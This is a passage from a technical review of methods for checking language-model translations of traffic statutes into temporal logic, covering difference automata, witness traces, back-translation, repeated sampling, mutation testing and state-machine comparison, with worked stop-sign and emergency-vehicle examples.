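Other researchers have asked lawyers and programmers to encode the same statute independently. Escher's early report, *Cod(e)ifying The Law*, describes individuals and teams from both fields who each built a tool to tell members of the public whether the statute applied to them. The preliminary results showed "considerable variation" in how participants understood and encoded the law, what resources they used and how confident they were. The finished study by Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) reached the stronger conclusion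 that such translation is "fertile ground for errors, misunderstandings, and policy distortions" because of the divide between the two disciplines (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *Code-ifying the Law*, 2024).

These experiments suggest that a reference written by a single expert, or by a team from one discipline, records only one of several possible readings. They don't provide an agreement rate for traffic formulas, but publishing two independent formalizations of even 20 rules would give a first estimate of the ceiling on translation scores.

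Scorers could also accept more than one formula as correct by adapting the German motorway project's separate rules for certain compliance and certain violation. An expert would write a strict formula that accepts only clearly lawful driving and a loose one that rejects only clear violations. A translation would count as correct if it accepted everything the strict formula accepts and rejected everything the loose one rejects, which automata can check.

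For the signalling rule, the "throughout" version could serve as the strict formula and the published reference as the loose one. A translation that requires the signal for the last two seconds would then pass, and the one that lets drivers signal only after pulling out would still fail.

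## Checking a translation when no reference exists

Researchers can score a translation against an expert's formula only if one exists, and most traffic rules have none. Virginia's driving code has 207 numbered sections, of which 114 apply to automated driving. When Saha and colleagues studied the code, researchers had written formulas for six of those 114. For the other 108, their system NeuroSTAR compares several translations of each and looks for traces on which they disagree.

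### From disagreement to correction

NeuroSTAR starts with four candidate formulas. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5 each write two, one at a low and one at a high temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies. Once the candidates have passed the checks on grammar and predicates, software turns each one into an automaton. If D_i is the automaton for candidate i, the software builds two difference automata for it:

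U_i = D_i \ ⋃ D_j

V_i = (⋃ D_j) \ D_i

Here ⋃ D_j combines all the other candidates, and the backslash means "minus". U_i accepts the traces that only candidate i accepts. V_i accepts the traces that candidate i rejects but at least one other candidate accepts.

Suppose the rule is "stop before entering the junction, and give way to traffic on the main road", and there are only two candidates:

A: (¬enters U stopped) ∨ G ¬enters

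B: F stopped

Candidate A requires the car either to stop before entering or never to enter, while Candidate B requires only that it stop at some point.

| Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Stopped | Enters | Accepts | Accepts |
| Moving | Enters | Stopped | Rejects | Accepts |
| Moving | Moving | Moving | Accepts | Rejects |
| Moving | Enters | Moving | Rejects | Rejects |

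The difference automata pick out the traces in the two middle rows. A language model judge receives the rule and these traces, and decides whether each is lawful. Stopping after entering is unlawful, so the feedback for B is to exclude that trace. A car that is still approaching when the recording ends has not broken the rule, so B should accept the trace where this happens. Candidate A needs no correction, and B's next version should have the same meaning as A.

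Saha and colleagues argue that models are better at judging a single trace than at writing a complete formula. A difference automaton can accept too many traces to judge them all, so the software selects a few that together cover as many of the automaton's transitions as possible. For the Virginia code, it selects at most ten traces, each up to ten moments long.

Each model then revises its formula using the judge's decisions and reasons, along with an anonymous list of all the candidates. The process ends when all the formulas are equivalent, or when at least three need few corrections and the most central of these, measured by Jaccard distance, is close enough to another. NeuroSTAR returns that central formula.

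On the two benchmarks without ambiguous sentences, NeuroSTAR reached 96.4% and 100%, about three percentage points more than ordinary prompting on each. The Virginia study has no such comparison, so it doesn't show how much the revisions helped.

### Why the models can agree on a mistake

Neither stop-sign candidate includes the duty to give way. A car that stops and then pulls out in front of a truck satisfies both, so neither difference automaton contains that trace and the judge never receives it. If all four candidates are equivalent in the first round, NeuroSTAR accepts them without judging any trace. Saha and colleagues accept the risk of a shared error because, in their tests, the models were right together much more often than they were wrong together.

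Models translating traffic law can make the same mistake in more ways. All four candidates use the same predicate list, so a missing predicate affects them all. Agreement in later rounds is weaker evidence than agreement at the start, because by then each model has seen the others' formulas. Kimi K2.5 writes two of the candidates and is also the judge, so it can pass its misreading on to Gemini.

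### One violating trace for each law

The Virginia sections are long and often refer to one another, so the researchers supplied the text of any section a law cites. The formulas converged for 107 of the 108 sections. One of the 107 was trivially true, meaning no trace could violate it.

For each of the other 106, the software produced the shortest trace that violated the formula, choosing at random among ties. Such a trace, which shows by example what a formula accepts or rejects, is called a witness trace. Two of the researchers judged whether the trace also broke the law, and a third joined if they disagreed. They were told to answer yes only if they were sure. In 89 cases (84%), the majority answered yes.

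A correct formula rejects only unlawful traces, so a single lawful trace among those it rejects proves it wrong. If a rejected trace is unlawful, the formula is right about that trace but may still be wrong about others.

Both stop-sign candidates could pass this review. The shortest trace that violates A has one moment, in which the car enters the junction without having stopped. That is an offence, so A passes even though it omits the duty to give way. Two equally short traces violate B. In the first, the car enters the junction without stopping, and in the second, it is still driving towards the junction, which is not an offence. B passes if the software picks the first trace and fails if it picks the second.

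The 84% is therefore not the share of correct formulas. The paper's abstract describes it as the share of sections whose "necessary temporal semantics" NeuroSTAR can capture, but one trace per section is not enough to establish that.

One formula that Saha and colleagues present as an example of the method's strengths shows what the review can miss. Under § 46.2-829, a driver must pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle, stop, and stay there until it has passed, unless an officer directs otherwise. With shorter predicate names, the formula is

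G(siren ∧ ¬officer → F(pulled_over ∧ ((pulled_over U (¬siren ∨ officer)) ∨ G pulled_over)))

The predicate siren means that an emergency vehicle is approaching with its lights and siren on. The formula handles the exception for officers, but F sets no deadline. If a car ignores an ambulance, drives on and parks at the roadside ten minutes later, pulled_over is then true and siren is false, so the "until" part holds immediately and the formula accepts the whole drive. Reviewers who examine only rejected traces would therefore miss the fault. Saha and colleagues suggest reviewing accepted traces too in future evaluations.

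The review also doesn't measure whether a formula is detailed enough to use. Virginia's section on aggressive driving lists several kinds of conduct, including speeding and following too closely. NeuroSTAR translates it as G(¬ego_aggressive_driving). Any trace that violates this formula contains aggressive driving by definition, so raters would accept it, but a tester can't run the formula until someone writes the listed conduct into the predicate. Saha and colleagues consider such gaps in the predicate list the main limitation of their results. Distances and speeds in the law often disappeared from the formulas for the same reason.

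### Translating the formula back into English

A simpler check is to have a model translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the rule. Candidate A would become something like "the car does not enter the junction until it has stopped", and a reader could see that the requirement to give way is missing.

The result depends on how the two texts are compared. *VeriTrans* (Liu and Srivastava, 2026) uses a score based on the words they share. Such a score can treat "the car stops before it enters" and "the car enters before it stops" as identical. The paper tests the score on 2,100 puzzles in propositional logic, which has no temporal operators. Among translations that scored at least 90 out of 100, 98% were equivalent to the reference, but so were 54% of those that scored below 70. A low score is therefore a reason to check a formula, but it doesn't prove the formula wrong.

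A language model can compare the meaning of the rule with that of the formula's translation back into English, instead of comparing their words, but the English wording can obscure the same error in both. For example, the formula stopped U green becomes "the car stays stopped until the light is green". This matches the rule almost word for word, but doesn't make clear that the formula requires the light to eventually turn green.

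*NeuroNL2LTL* describes an exact round trip that avoids this ambiguity. Software converts a formula into a restricted intermediate language and back, and an equivalence checker confirms that the meaning hasn't changed. This checks the conversion software, but not whether the model translated the original sentence correctly. Li and colleagues use a round trip to improve the translation, turning the first formula into English and that English into a second formula. If the first formula lacks a condition, the second will probably lack it too.

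### Asking for the same translation several times

Repeated sampling, or self-consistency, checks whether a model gives equivalent answers when it translates the same rule several times. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with back-translation, using GPT-5.2 to translate each instruction into signal temporal logic five times. Nearly half of the translations were wrong. The error rate was 77.8% where the samples disagreed and still 37.5% where they agreed.

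Wang and colleagues compared the two checks by calculating how often each ranks a randomly chosen wrong translation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one; guessing would give 50%.

| Check | Temporal logic, GPT-5.2 | Spatial robot tasks, specially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 66% | 87% |
| Back-translation | 63% | 87% |
| Both combined | 71% | 92% |
| Model compares formula and instruction directly | 63% | 89% |

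Combining repeated sampling with back-translation helps because repeated sampling detects instructions that the model translates inconsistently, while back-translation can detect some that it mistranslates every time. But comparing the formula directly with the instruction worked about as well as back-translation, so the English version may be more useful to human reviewers than to a model. Neither repeated sampling nor back-translation can resolve an ambiguous instruction, and the benchmark itself pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas.

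Wang and colleagues use the combined score to decide whether to accept or withhold each translation. They set the threshold so that wrong acceptances average at most 10% of all instructions. At that limit, the system accepted 35% of the temporal logic translations. If wrong acceptances reached the full 10%, about 29% of the accepted formulas would be wrong. Setting the threshold requires a sample of translations with known correct answers, so a team applying the method to traffic law would first need experts to write formulas for some of the rules.

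Different models can also make the same mistake. AutoMT, the testing system by Liang and colleagues, chooses among translations from three models. For California's rule that a green light means go, it selected "keep current speed", under which a car waiting at the light would stay stopped. As with AutoMT's speed-limit rule, the condition that makes the test valid appears only in a later step.

### Replaying lawful and unlawful driving

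Replaying recorded driving tests how the software computes a predicate such as "stopped", which none of these text and formula comparisons do. Several teams also use recorded driving to choose thresholds. *No driver, No Regulation?* discusses its thresholds in light of driving recorded on Chinese highways and at intersections. Stewart (2024), in *Traffic Rule Checking and Validation*, derives thresholds and violation rates for stop signs, speed limits and tailgating from naturalistic driving. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguity to Precision*, handle vague terms such as "not impede" with safety-critical events from six intersections in three Chinese cities. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation, Optimization, Verification of Traffic Rules for Automated Vehicles*, address vague propositions and missing numbers in rules for changing lanes on freeways.

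Recordings show what drivers do, which may not be what the law requires. If most drivers roll through a stop sign at 5 km/h, a threshold fitted to their behaviour would count rolling at that speed as stopping. Dangerous encounters are a better guide to what "impede" means, but a driver can impede someone without creating danger.

Recordings of ordinary traffic, such as the German motorway recordings, can expose false alarms but contain few examples of most offences. The tester therefore also needs unlawful traces, which an engineer can write by hand or produce in a simulator. If it is unclear whether a trace is lawful, a lawyer needs to decide.

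### Altering the formula on purpose

A tester can check whether a set of labelled traces is good enough by altering the formula and seeing whether any verdict changes, which software engineers call mutation testing. Suppose the tester has three traces for the stop-sign rule and tries two alterations of candidate A.

| Formula | Stops, then enters | Enters without stopping | Still approaching at the end |
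|---|---|---|---|
| (¬enters U stopped) ∨ G ¬enters | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| ¬enters U stopped | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| F stopped ∨ G ¬enters | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The traces detect the missing "never enters" alternative in the middle formula but not the change from "until" to "eventually" in the bottom one, so they would also miss that error in a real translation. A difference automaton for the original and altered formulas can supply the missing trace, in which a car enters the junction and then stops. Once someone has labelled this trace unlawful, the set of traces can detect the error.

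Some alterations don't change the meaning, so no trace can distinguish the altered version from the original. An equivalence check can identify these alterations so that nobody wastes time looking for such a trace.

Mutation testing measures the quality of the traces, not of the translation. Candidate A has no condition for giving way, so altering its existing parts may never lead anyone to write a trace that involves giving way.

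### A second version of the rule

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules*, test a formula against a second description of the same rule. Their example is a Chinese rule against successive lane changes, which they interpret as two changes in the same direction within ten seconds. They write an MTL formula for the rule and separately build a state machine by hand. The machine reports a violation if the car crosses to the left again while the machine is in the state "has recently moved left". After ten seconds without another change, the machine returns to its neutral state.

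A model checker then explored every possible sequence of lane changes over 25 seconds, in one-second steps. It checked 16,666,625 states and found no disagreement. The formula also satisfied three properties that the researchers had derived from the rule, including that moving left, right and left again is not a violation.

To test the method, they replaced the formula with a simpler one that forbids crossing to the left if the car has already done so in the last ten seconds. The model checker found that this formula reports a violation when the car moves left, then right, then left again, while the state machine does not. The formula also failed the property about that sequence.

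This is close to mutation testing, although it uses only one wrong formula. It shows that the method can catch a mistake an engineer might plausibly make. But the same team wrote the formula, the machine and the properties, so all three can contain the same misreading. If a court decided that weaving left, right and left within ten seconds did break the rule, the method would have rejected the correct formula. The team also chose the ten-second window.

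Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully guarantee that the state machine is accurate, but argue that people can easily compare its diagram with the rule. However, complex machines can take hundreds of lines of code, and the comparison often takes hours. It also doesn't catch errors in the data. They note that a car could speed between two samples without being detected, and that an error in its measured position can make it appear to be on a lane line.

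These checks cover one rule at a time, so they can miss conflicts between rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes using a model checker to find them. Suppose one formula requires a car to move when the light is green, and another requires it to stay still while an ambulance passes. No car can satisfy both when an ambulance passes during a green light. The model checker can find this conflict, but a lawyer has to decide whether it comes from the law or the translation, and which rule takes priority.

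### What lawyers and engineers need to see

The table shows how five possible errors in a stop-sign formula could come to light.

| Error | Could reveal it | Could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping after entering counts | Comparison with another candidate | Replay of ordinary traffic |
| No duty to give way | Back-translation compared with the full rule | Comparison of candidates that all omit the duty |
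| A car fails if the recording ends before it reaches the junction | Replay of ordinary traffic | Back-translation |
| "Stopped" means slower than 5 km/h | An engineer checking recorded speeds | Any check that uses only the predicates' names |
| The car must stop for three seconds | A lawyer reviewing a rejected two-second stop | A state machine with the same time limit |

Maierhofer and colleagues let lawyers check the plain-language version of a rule before it becomes a formula. Witness traces would let the same lawyers check the formula too, without learning temporal logic. Saha and colleagues switched to traces because they found that comparing a formula's structure with hundreds of words of law was difficult and slow.

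The trace has to include measurements as well as predicates. A lawyer who sees only that "stopped" is true will probably approve it, but one who sees that the car crossed the line at 4 km/h can object to the threshold. An engineer then has to check that the measurements are correct and that the software computes the predicate from them as intended.

Reviewing accepted traces can also give a rough upper limit on the share that contain missed violations. If a lawyer examines 60 randomly chosen accepted traces and finds no offence, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of accepted traces contain one. This limit applies only to the kind of driving sampled. If an ambulance appears in one drive in a thousand, the 60 traces will probably include none, and the reviewer will learn nothing about the rule on making way.
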